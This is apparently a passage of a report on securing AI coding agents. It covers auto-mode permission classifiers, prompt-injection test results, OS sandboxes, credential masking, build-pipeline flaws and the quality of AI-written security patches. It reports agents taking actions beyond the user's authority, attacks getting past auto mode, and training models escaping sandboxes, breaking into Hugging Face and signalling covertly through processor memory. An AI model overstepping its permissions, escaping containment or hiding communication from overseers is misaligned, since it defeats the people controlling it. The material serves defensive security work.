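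Despite these weaknesses, the gap is too large to dismiss, because developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode. The trial is good evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers better than people who approve requests out of habit. It provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with an expert who receives a few well-explained requests a day.

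### Real sessions and tests by outsiders

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

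This comparison supports the trial's findings but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many there were or how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic by adding artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. The new version missed 7% of the combined set of attacks, down from 12%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

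Auto mode's least favourable result comes from an independent test on unclear requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts in which the user's goal is clear but the permitted scope or risk is not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

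Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. But among the actions that it did review, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its decisions were no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues point out that AmPermBench doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose unclear cases. Their result also depends on labels that people could dispute. Another Claude model first judged which actions went too far, with people checking its work, and Turan's simulated reviewers show how much reasonable judgements of risk can differ. Even so, the failures resemble the mistake Anthropic found in its own misses, which was reading too much permission into a vague request.

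The 81.0% figure applies to the version available in spring 2026. Anthropic has since moved the default classifier to Claude Sonnet 5 and added rules for many more situations. Repeating AmPermBench would show whether these changes help with vague requests. The trial could not test this because its commands were obvious.

### Prompt injection with and without a reviewer

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether prompt injection could make coding agents leak data, commit fraud or help steal login details. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026.

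| Model and harness | Attacks that succeeded with the automatic reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code 2.1.205 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 0.144.5 | 5.83% | 19.03% |

This result reflects the models' own resistance to attack more than the effect of auto mode. With the checks off, fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a much larger measurable difference, preventing more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

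The comparison between the companies also has limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and kept them from Anthropic, so the attacks were new to every model in the test. Attacks developed against Codex might have produced a different ranking. Both harnesses used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

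Even if prompt injection fails in all 72 test scenarios, it could still succeed in up to about 4% of new scenarios of the same type. Repeating a scenario ten times adds less information than testing ten different ones.

A determined attacker can also adapt to the product. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August a security researcher, Rehberger, got attacks past Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four out of five attempts, depending on the variant. Five attempts per variant are too few to establish the exact success rate, but the successes show that the protection can fail.

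### The current defaults and what to leave to people

Auto mode went from an experiment to the default in less than a year. When it appeared in March 2026, it was available only on Team plans and an administrator had to approve it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, it is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, according to Anthropic.

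Automated runs that don't set a mode are an exception. They start in manual mode, and the harness denies any action that would need a person's approval. Sessions also start in manual mode at organisations with special settings for American health data. Any organisation can turn auto mode off.

Auto mode's rules have also changed. In March, they blocked a push straight to a project's main branch. They now allow it unless the content breaks another rule, for example by exposing secrets. If the online shop releases whatever reaches its main branch, the agent's repair to the sales report could go live before a person has read it, although the code host's protection for the branch would still apply.

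Codex users still choose whether to turn on Auto-review. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes an option, added in August, that lets them turn it on when they start Codex, without editing a settings file.

Both companies advise keeping other protections. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace review of sensitive operations. Users can also combine auto mode with fixed rules. An "ask" rule can bring back the permission prompt just for pushes, while a "deny" rule blocks matching commands in every mode.

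An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", also makes the classifier block matching actions, but only until the harness drops that message from a long session. A team that never wants an agent to touch a production database should therefore use a "deny" rule and also give the agent credentials that don't work on that database.

"Ask" rules suit actions that are sometimes right but hard to undo, such as a production release. There should be few enough of them for the user to read each request, and the prompt should state what will change and whether it can be undone. Yan's participants show the risk of choosing "ask" for everything, since a prompt gives no protection if the user approves it out of habit.

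## Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A sandbox limits what an action can do while it runs, even if the user approved it at a permission prompt or an automatic reviewer allowed it. If a user approves a test run without noticing that one of the tests deletes files outside the project, the sandbox can still stop the deletion.

### How the operating system confines a command

A sandbox applies to a process, which is a running program, and to everything that process starts. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes how this works in OpenAI's agent:

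1. The model requests a command, such as a run of the sales report's tests.
2. The harness, which has the developer's ordinary rights, has the operating system start the command with reduced rights.
3. The tests start other programs, and each one inherits the reduced rights.
4. When any of these programs tries to change a file or open a network connection, the operating system checks the limits and refuses anything outside them.

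This inheritance lets a sandbox contain a Python script, which a rule that only names permitted programs cannot do.

macOS has a suitable tool built in, called Seatbelt, and Codex gives it a profile that lists what a command may do. On Linux, Codex uses two tools together. Bubblewrap gives a command a restricted view of the computer, and seccomp limits the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

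Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Until OpenAI built one, Codex users on Windows had to approve nearly every command or remove all the limits. Wiesen considered three existing tools:

- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need to access, which a coding agent does not.
- Windows Sandbox creates a temporary virtual machine, but the agent has to work on the developer's real project with the developer's own tools. The Home edition of Windows also lacks this feature.
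- Integrity labels could open the project to the agent by marking it as writable for low-trust programs, but every other low-trust program on the computer could then write there too.

The first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex limited file changes well but network access poorly. It changed the settings that programs normally check before connecting so that most connections would fail, but a program that ignored those settings could still connect. The current version creates separate Windows users to run the agent's commands, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. An administrator has to approve this setup, but Codex keeps a fallback that needs no administrator approval and has weaker network limits.

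### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three sandbox modes for Codex. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit the workspace and run ordinary commands there. Full access removes the file and network limits. Codex recommends workspace-write for a folder under version control, where a bad edit is easier to reverse, and read-only for other folders.

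Claude Code's sandbox uses the same tools on macOS and Linux, but its defaults are looser.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| Covers | Commands and the agent's own file edits | Shell commands only |
| Files it lets commands change | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
| Files it lets commands read | Almost all | Almost all |
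| Network | Off | No sites allowed at first; a new site needs a decision |
| Works directly on Windows | Yes | No |
| If it cannot enforce the limits | Refuses the command | Runs the command without a sandbox, unless the settings forbid it |

The refusals in the last row come from Codex's permission profiles, a beta feature that combines file and network rules under one name. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that a narrow rule overrides a broad one, so a team can make a project writable but still block the files that hold its passwords. Blocking sensitive files is worth doing in either product, because by default a command can read a private key anywhere in the user's account.

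Claude Code's sandbox has narrower coverage, which can mislead a user who has turned it on. A sandbox rule against reading a folder does not stop Claude's built-in file reader, which follows separate permission rules. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Anthropic notes that an existing rule allowing the command also approves this second attempt, without a prompt. A developer who once allowed a download tool may therefore have allowed it to run without the sandbox's limits. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off.

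According to IT Brief New Zealand, research by Plaskett found that protections vary widely between products, operating systems and configurations, and that the graphical and command-line versions of one product may use different controls. A company therefore needs to check the exact version its developers run.

### Containers and virtual machines

A team can also run the whole agent, together with its file tools and helper programs, inside a container or virtual machine. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs, though it normally shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel.

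| Isolation | What it confines | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for each command | Shell commands and the programs they start | Some tools stop working |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | The agent, its file tools and its helpers | Someone must list every folder and site the agent needs |
| Container | Everything inside the container | Someone must build and maintain it |
| Virtual machine | Everything inside, with a separate kernel | The most setup and computing resources |

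Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest of these. It advises against relying on the command sandbox alone when nobody is watching the agent, because it doesn't cover the file tools and helpers. If a user turns off all permission checks, Anthropic says to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which extends the command sandbox to the full program.

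In *Agentic Coding*, the British courts service (HMCTS) requires its developers to run agents in a dev container, a container that a code editor can open as a workspace, so that an agent working on one project can't reach the others.

A container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a dev container, a malicious project can send out anything stored in the container, including the login for Codex itself. OpenAI therefore recommends running Codex this way only for trusted projects, although a developer may want a container most when opening an unfamiliar project. Keeping Codex's own sandbox on inside the container reduces the risk, provided the container allows the sandbox to run.

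### How a blocked download gets a decision

The online shop's spreadsheet feature shows how a network limit works. The agent has chosen a package and has to download it. With Codex's default settings:

1. The harness starts the package manager inside the sandbox.
2. The package manager tries to contact the registry. Network access is off, so the connection fails.
3. The agent asks for an exception. The request goes to the user, or to the automatic reviewer if the user has turned it on.
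4. The user can refuse, approve this one command, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.
5. If the answer is yes, the package manager runs again and downloads the package.

The permission profile does not govern an approved exception, so the installation may get more access than a download needs. A user can grant less access by turning on network access and listing the registry as the only allowed site, which keeps the installation inside the sandbox. If the user turns on network access for the default sandbox but not the destination rules, commands can reach the entire internet.

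When a sandboxed command needs a site that isn't yet allowed, Claude Code keeps the command in the sandbox and asks about the site. In manual mode, a plain "yes" allows the site for the rest of the session, and another option saves that permission for future sessions. In auto mode, Claude lists the sites that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list and the command together. Approval then lasts only while that command runs.

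This last design is the strictest, and it would help against malware like the poisoned Tensorlake release. If the agent listed only the registry, the malicious code could start during installation but could not send stolen tokens to a different server. The refusal would also name the site, which might alert the agent or the user to the problem. But an agent trying to complete its task might add the site to its list and try again, so protection would then depend on the classifier.

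Session-long approvals are convenient but weaker than approving each action. NVIDIA advises against relying on controls that let an action run repeatedly after one approval. Codex and Claude Code both offer approvals of this kind.

### What a list of allowed sites can and cannot stop

An allowlist blocks every site except those on it. In Codex, an empty allowlist blocks all sites, and a rule that denies a site overrides any rule that allows it. An administrator can allow one exact address or all addresses under a domain name.

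A public-looking domain name can lead to a private address inside the company, so checking the name alone is not enough. Codex looks up the address before connecting and refuses local and private ones unless someone has allowed them. OpenAI says this check reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and recommends additional controls at a lower layer of the network if an attacker might manipulate the lookup.

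An allowlist also doesn't restrict the data exchanged with an approved site. If the agent can reach a large code host, it may be able to upload the shop's source code to a stranger's project there. If it can reach a package registry, it can download a malicious release. Claude Code's proxy, which relays a sandboxed command's network traffic, normally does not inspect encrypted connections, so a hostile program might disguise its real destination. A company can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but it must then install and protect the certificates this requires.

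Web searches need a separate limit because they do not pass through the command sandbox. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to time a prompt injection, though a stored page can still contain one.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An agent cannot leak a credential it never receives. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts, which works if the secrets are needed only during setup. For tasks that need a credential throughout, Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token in a separate proxy and give the agent a more limited token.

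Claude Code can do something similar on the developer's own machine by masking a credential:

1. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real token.
2. The command sends a request containing the placeholder.
3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks whether the destination may receive the token. If so, it replaces the placeholder with the real value.
4. The server accepts the request, although neither the command nor its logs ever contained the token.

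Masking credentials takes careful setup. The proxy has to decrypt the connection to insert the real token, and this decryption depends on an experimental setting. If the user doesn't specify which sites may receive a token, the proxy sends it with masked requests to any allowed site. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but can only block credential files, so tools that need those files stop working.

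Some defaults are also weak. Claude Code protects only the credentials that someone has listed. When a user masks part of a file, a search pattern identifies the secret. If the pattern finds nothing, commands can read the real file by default, though a stricter setting blocks the file.

Masking prevents theft but not misuse. An agent that can push code through the proxy can still push the wrong code, so the token should have few rights. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends short-lived credentials limited to the current task. For the sales report, this could be a token that works for one repository and expires after an hour. The expiry limits how long a thief can use the token but does little against mistakes the agent makes while the token is valid.

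### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

In May, OpenAI (2026) published the main controls on its own employees' use of Codex:

- Sandbox: employees can use read-only or workspace-write mode, but not full access.
- Network: Codex can contact expected sites, cannot contact certain others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use stored pages.
- Credentials: the operating system's protected store holds the logins for Codex and its connected tools, and employees must sign in through the company's own workspace.
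- Commands: common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, can run outside the sandbox without approval. Rules block certain dangerous commands or require approval for them.
- Exceptions: the automatic reviewer handles requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

Administrators set the required limits centrally, and employees cannot override them. If they could, a developer frustrated by a blocked download might remove the limit, as the Cursor user did with the delete protection.

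Central control depends on which settings it covers. In Claude Code, a managed on/off setting overrides the developer's choice. But Claude Code combines the company's list of allowed sites or folders with the developer's own, so a developer can add entries unless the administrator locks the list. A project's files can also contain settings. Before version 2.1.285, these could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off in their own settings. The user's choice to keep them off now takes precedence.

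OpenAI also collects logs of prompts, approvals, command results and network decisions. Ordinary security software might record only that a program opened a connection, while the agent's log shows what the user asked for. When an alert arrives, an AI triage agent reads the relevant logs and reports to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or a real threat. Administrators can also use the logs to see how often the network rules interrupt people, and adjust the rules accordingly.

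Codex does not export logs by default, and its standard settings remove prompt text because it may contain source code or personal data. The configuration OpenAI published for internal use keeps that text. An agent without network access also cannot export logs until someone allows the destination.

OpenAI describes a plausible setup but gives no figures for attacks stopped, false alarms or working time lost, so its account doesn't show how well the setup works. Few companies could copy the triage system quickly, but the required sandbox modes and the short list of allowed sites are much easier to adopt.

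### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that researchers at Pillar found several coding agents that let programs outside the sandbox trust files written inside it. Pillar sells protection against this problem, but OpenAI also warns Codex users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and startup files as sensitive, because other programs may later run them outside the sandbox.

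Cohen and colleagues recommend starting with a sandbox that denies everything and then adding the permissions the work requires. A sandbox that allows everything by default is safe only if its makers have thought of every danger. In the stricter design, a forgotten rule usually blocks a task, which someone will notice and report.

They also recommend treating configuration files as sensitive if they can cause a program to run. Codex makes its own settings folder and the project's version history read-only, even in a writable workspace. Claude Code's sandbox protects a longer list, including its own settings, shell startup files and the settings of common code editors. OWASP adds agents' standing instruction files, because a malicious change to them would affect every later session. It advises reviewing changes to these files as strictly as changes to the release system.

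This protection sometimes blocks legitimate work. Merging two versions of a project with Git can fail in Claude Code if the merge has to replace a protected file. Files that the agent is supposed to edit cannot have this protection. If the agent changes the sales report's tests and the developer runs them in an ordinary terminal, the tests run with the developer's full rights. The developer should read the changes first or run the tests in a container.

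Cohen and colleagues also advise putting helper programs under the same limits as the agent where possible. A code editor may start several helper programs, for example to inspect the project or find the right version of Python. Running the editor's tools and the agent in one container or virtual machine applies the same limits to everything inside.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime also covers helpers that Claude Code starts, but its protection is less complete on Linux, where it lists the files to protect only at startup. It can therefore miss sensitive files in a project that the agent downloads or creates later in the session. Anthropic advises users to check the writable folders after an unattended run.

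### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test, package and release software. Many teams now add an agent that reviews pull requests or fixes failed tests. The agent may read text from strangers while the pipeline holds the company's release credentials, and no developer is present to answer a permission prompt.

Meged, a founding engineer at the security firm Novee, tested the agents in pipelines that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use for their own projects. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Anthropic's pipeline disclosed secrets and that Google's failed to enforce a restriction its operator had set. In OpenAI's pipeline, a stage could trust material that an earlier stage had left in their shared workspace. Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported, but Meged kept finding related ones.

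Meged attributes the failures to decisions that were each reasonable but became unsafe when combined. One stage approves a command because the command only reads data, and a later stage that normally publishes results then publishes the output. If the data is secret, this leaks it. Meged therefore advises teams to trace where each result goes and check it again before a stage with different permissions uses it.

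OWASP's advice on narrow credentials, isolation and approval fits well with this. For the online shop, a team could arrange the pipeline as follows:

1. The agent reviews a proposed change in an isolated environment. It can read the project but has no release credentials.
2. A separate stage receives only the text of the review, checks it for secrets and posts it. Its token permits comments and nothing else.
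3. After a person approves the change, the release stage builds the program from a fresh copy of the approved code. Only this stage receives the release token.

The stages should each have their own workspace, since a file left by the agent could otherwise affect the release. This takes some extra time, because each stage has to set up its own environment. A person still has to read the change, because malicious code approved at the last step gets the rights that the earlier stages withheld.

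### Damage inside the boundary, and the cost of the limits

A sandbox does not stop the agent from writing insecure code or deleting work inside the project. OpenAI recommends frequent commits so that developers can reverse bad edits. Tests and code review have to catch insecure code.

A sandboxed agent still sends the prompt and the files it reads to its model provider, which for Claude is Anthropic or another chosen provider. A company that cannot let certain code leave its premises needs a different arrangement, such as running a model on its own computers.

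A sandbox may also leave connected services unrestricted. Even if a sandboxed command has no network access, an MCP tool may be able to change a production database through its own connection. Codex always asks for approval when an MCP tool's action is labeled destructive, but this safeguard depends on the label being correct. Restricting the permissions of the tool's database account is more reliable.

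The limits also slow developers down. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a common Linux system, an administrator may have to change a security policy before Claude Code's sandbox will start. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, does not work inside that sandbox. Most database programs cannot connect, even to an allowed site, because they do not use the proxy. These problems are in addition to the drop in task completion that Davidovich and colleagues measured under strict policies.

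When a tool doesn't work properly in the sandbox, users often let it run outside with all of their permissions. If the tool runs a script from the project, the agent may have edited that script beforehand, and those edits would also run outside the sandbox. Granting access to one extra folder or site is safer when that solves the problem. Otherwise, the exception should cover one specific command that the user reviews each time.

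### Official advice and working offline

Government agencies began to publish advice on agents in 2026. In May, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which covers agents in general. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more specific interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions.

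According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that companies first decide how much autonomy a job needs. For higher-risk uses, it recommends a strong sandbox, network access only to approved destinations, a separate identity for each agent and short-lived credentials. It also advises companies to log what agents do and to be able to stop them immediately.

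The NCSC warns against relying only on protections built into the model or the agent. An agent may find a weakness in its own controls, so a company with sensitive systems should add a boundary that the agent's vendor doesn't supply, such as the company's own virtual machine or firewall. DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with all necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust option for the riskiest work.

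OpenAI has blocked internet access during training of its most advanced models until safeguards improve. In July, models in a security test escaped their sandbox through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In September, an agent system in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then paused this training. OpenAI resumed it on 1 October and announced the internet block later that month.

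Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that the models still practise browsing, but in an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers around the models: sandboxes that restrict their permissions, virtual machines that separate their work from the underlying computer, and network controls that isolate the whole group of machines.

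OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for ways through these barriers, and they have found several. After the July break-in, OpenAI kept a few outside connections to services for measurements, logs and logins, and the models found weaknesses in almost all of these services. They also escaped from virtual machines and exchanged messages through traces left in a processor's memory. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and now monitors for attempts to communicate. It concludes that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models.

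In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that stricter isolation had required substantial engineering work and delayed research, and that a significant number of jobs still had to be moved to the new environments. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

Models in training need stricter limits than a released coding agent because OpenAI has less evidence of how they will behave. But a team can use the same method for some ordinary work. The developer could download the online shop's packages, disconnect the agent's environment and then have the agent fix the date error in the sales report. This works less well for the spreadsheet feature, because the agent may not know which package it needs until it has started.

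## Using AI to find and repair flaws

A sandbox can limit the damage from a flaw, but the flaw stays in the code. Agents might remove inherited flaws, because they can audit an old project in hours and draft a patch for each problem they find. If they repaired old flaws faster than they added new ones, software would become safer overall.

The early results for speed are impressive. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 organisations had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Expertise also matters less than it did. Justicz, a startup founder with a hobbyist's interest in security, found a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu servers after an OpenAI model had searched for two hours, according to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released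 a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

### From a suspected flaw to an accepted fix

Suppose the online shop's sales report lets a regional manager open another region's figures. A careful repair takes five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Detection: an agent reads the code and reports that the web page never checks the manager's region. It could also miss the flaw, because the code may not state who is allowed to see what.
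2. Confirmation: the agent writes a test that logs in as one manager and requests another region's page. If the figures appear, the flaw is real. A test can mislead if it depends on a setting that the real shop never uses.
3. Patch: the agent changes the code until the test no longer gets the figures. It may fix only the route that the test takes.
4. Regression test: the project's other tests check that existing features still work. They cannot detect damage to a feature they do not cover.
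5. Human review: a developer who knows the project accepts or rejects the patch. A busy reviewer may look only at the test results.

The third step can leave the cause in place even when every test passes. If the agent adds the missing check to the web page, the page refuses the request, but the shop's spreadsheet download gets its figures from the same function, which still returns any region's data to any manager. The better patch puts the check in that function to protect the page, the download and any feature that uses the function later.

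A patch that blocks too much can also pass the confirmation test. If it blocked every manager from every report, only a test that managers can still open the reports they are allowed to see would catch the error.

### How well models find old flaws

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could find 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow. The model received the unpatched source code and had to produce an input that gave different results before and after the official fix. In some runs, the researchers also told it which rule the program broke.

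| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| The model reasons informally about whether the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing, which tries large numbers of varied inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths mathematically | 0 | 2 confirmed |

Knowing the rule made the largest difference. A team can supply some rules with little effort, for example by writing down that managers may see only their own region's sales.

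Newer models also did much better at code review. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement came from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model remembered, while Sonnet 4.5 found none.

### What Glasswing and Daybreak have fixed

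Besides giving its partners access to the model, Anthropic scans open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which on 2 November showed a steep drop between discovery and repair:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
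| Patched | 629 |

The firms have reviewed about one in six findings, and about one in eight reported flaws has a patch. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. The company sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the firms' review, partly because some maintainers asked for everything.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Unreviewed reports can be much less accurate. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) and VulnCheck, a vulnerability-intelligence company.

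VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 7,349 of the findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, total findings rose by 11,813 and the ledger gained 15 fixes. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time. Either way, the main problem is that users are no safer until someone fixes the flaw and they install the update.

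OpenAI's Project Daybreak puts more effort into repair. In its Patch the Planet programme, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings and write patches for maintainers. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 issues in 72 projects by early November, with 679 patches written and 472 accepted. About 23% of the issues had an accepted fix, roughly twice Glasswing's share. Supplying a patch with the report probably helps, though the two programmes cover different projects and count different kinds of problem.

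Even so, discovery is outpacing repair. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) recorded 1,995 issues and the same 679 patches on 25 October. By early November, the programme had added 60 issues but no patches.

Repairs can go faster when a company owns the code. Anthropic said in May that businesses had used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly without waiting for volunteer maintainers.

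### AI involvement in published fixes

Agents now also contribute to security fixes outside these programmes. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched for signs of coding agents in the fixes behind 35,774 GitHub security advisories, which are public notices about vulnerable packages, and found them for 469. In 448 of these cases, the change itself included a credit to an agent, most often Claude. The other 21 had only weaker evidence, such as a file in the project with instructions for agents. Of the 469 advisories, 200 were high severity and 49 were critical.

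The true number could be higher, since developers can use an agent without crediting it. A credit also doesn't show how much of the fix the agent wrote.

Agents did not clearly speed up the next stage, GitHub's review of the advisories. Review took an average of 21.95 days for advisories with signs of an agent and 19.45 days for others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures measure only the wait for review, so they don't show whether agents wrote fixes faster or whether the fixes were correct.

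### The race to patch PHP

The emergency fixes to PHP in October 2026 showed that AI can find a way to exploit a flaw long before maintainers can repair it. PHP runs about 70% of websites. Its maintainers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024, but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a satisfactory fix. At their request, the security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and found an exploitable vulnerability on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

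Finding the flaw took 12 days, and repairing it took about ten weeks. The cause was an old design decision about what PHP does when it runs out of memory, and the maintainers had to avoid breaking add-ons that relied on it. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) notes that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

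The maintainers planned to release the fix on 22 October but released it a day early after details leaked. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP*, quotes the security teams that watched the attacks. Amazon traced the first known attempt to 17 October, four days before the fix. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

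Attackers could also study the fix once it was released. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks without human help.

Many sites could not patch immediately because the official fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* reported that more than a third of PHP sites ran older versions. Some site owners and governments took their services offline. By 23 October, PHP had also announced a related flaw in the newly patched versions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

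About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, fewer than many had feared, partly because the attack was hard to carry out on real servers.

The weakness may have been dangerous even before researchers used AI to exploit it. OpenAI's researchers and Wiz also found exploitable flaws independently, so an attacker with a similar model might have done the same. The audit gave the maintainers a chance to act first, although the leak reduced that advantage.

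### How often an AI patch is correct

Tests consistently show that some AI patches stop an attack without properly repairing the program. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes. Each patch had to compile, pass the project's tests and stop the crash. The Georgia Tech researchers then checked the patches by hand.

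The best combination correctly fixed about 45 crashes (71%), compared with 33 for a 2025 agent. But about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong even with the best combinations, and about 40% were wrong with the weakest. Of the 145 wrong patches, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour and 38 treated only a symptom, for example by enlarging a block of memory without correcting the calculation that overfilled it.

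A Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs found a larger gap. Patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model it tested, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' own tests for the fix only about 61% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) gives the example of a PHP patch that stops the crash by rejecting any unusual input, which also breaks requests that PHP should accept.

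The least favourable results come from 1Password, which sells password-management software. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose six recent vulnerabilities whose fixes involved several parts of a program. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 made 6,480 attempts to patch them. The researchers excluded 400 in which the model seemed to look up the official fix. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full breakdown of the remaining 6,080:

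| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw with no unwanted change | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered dangerous characters from the input when the proper fix was to replace the unsafe component that processed it.

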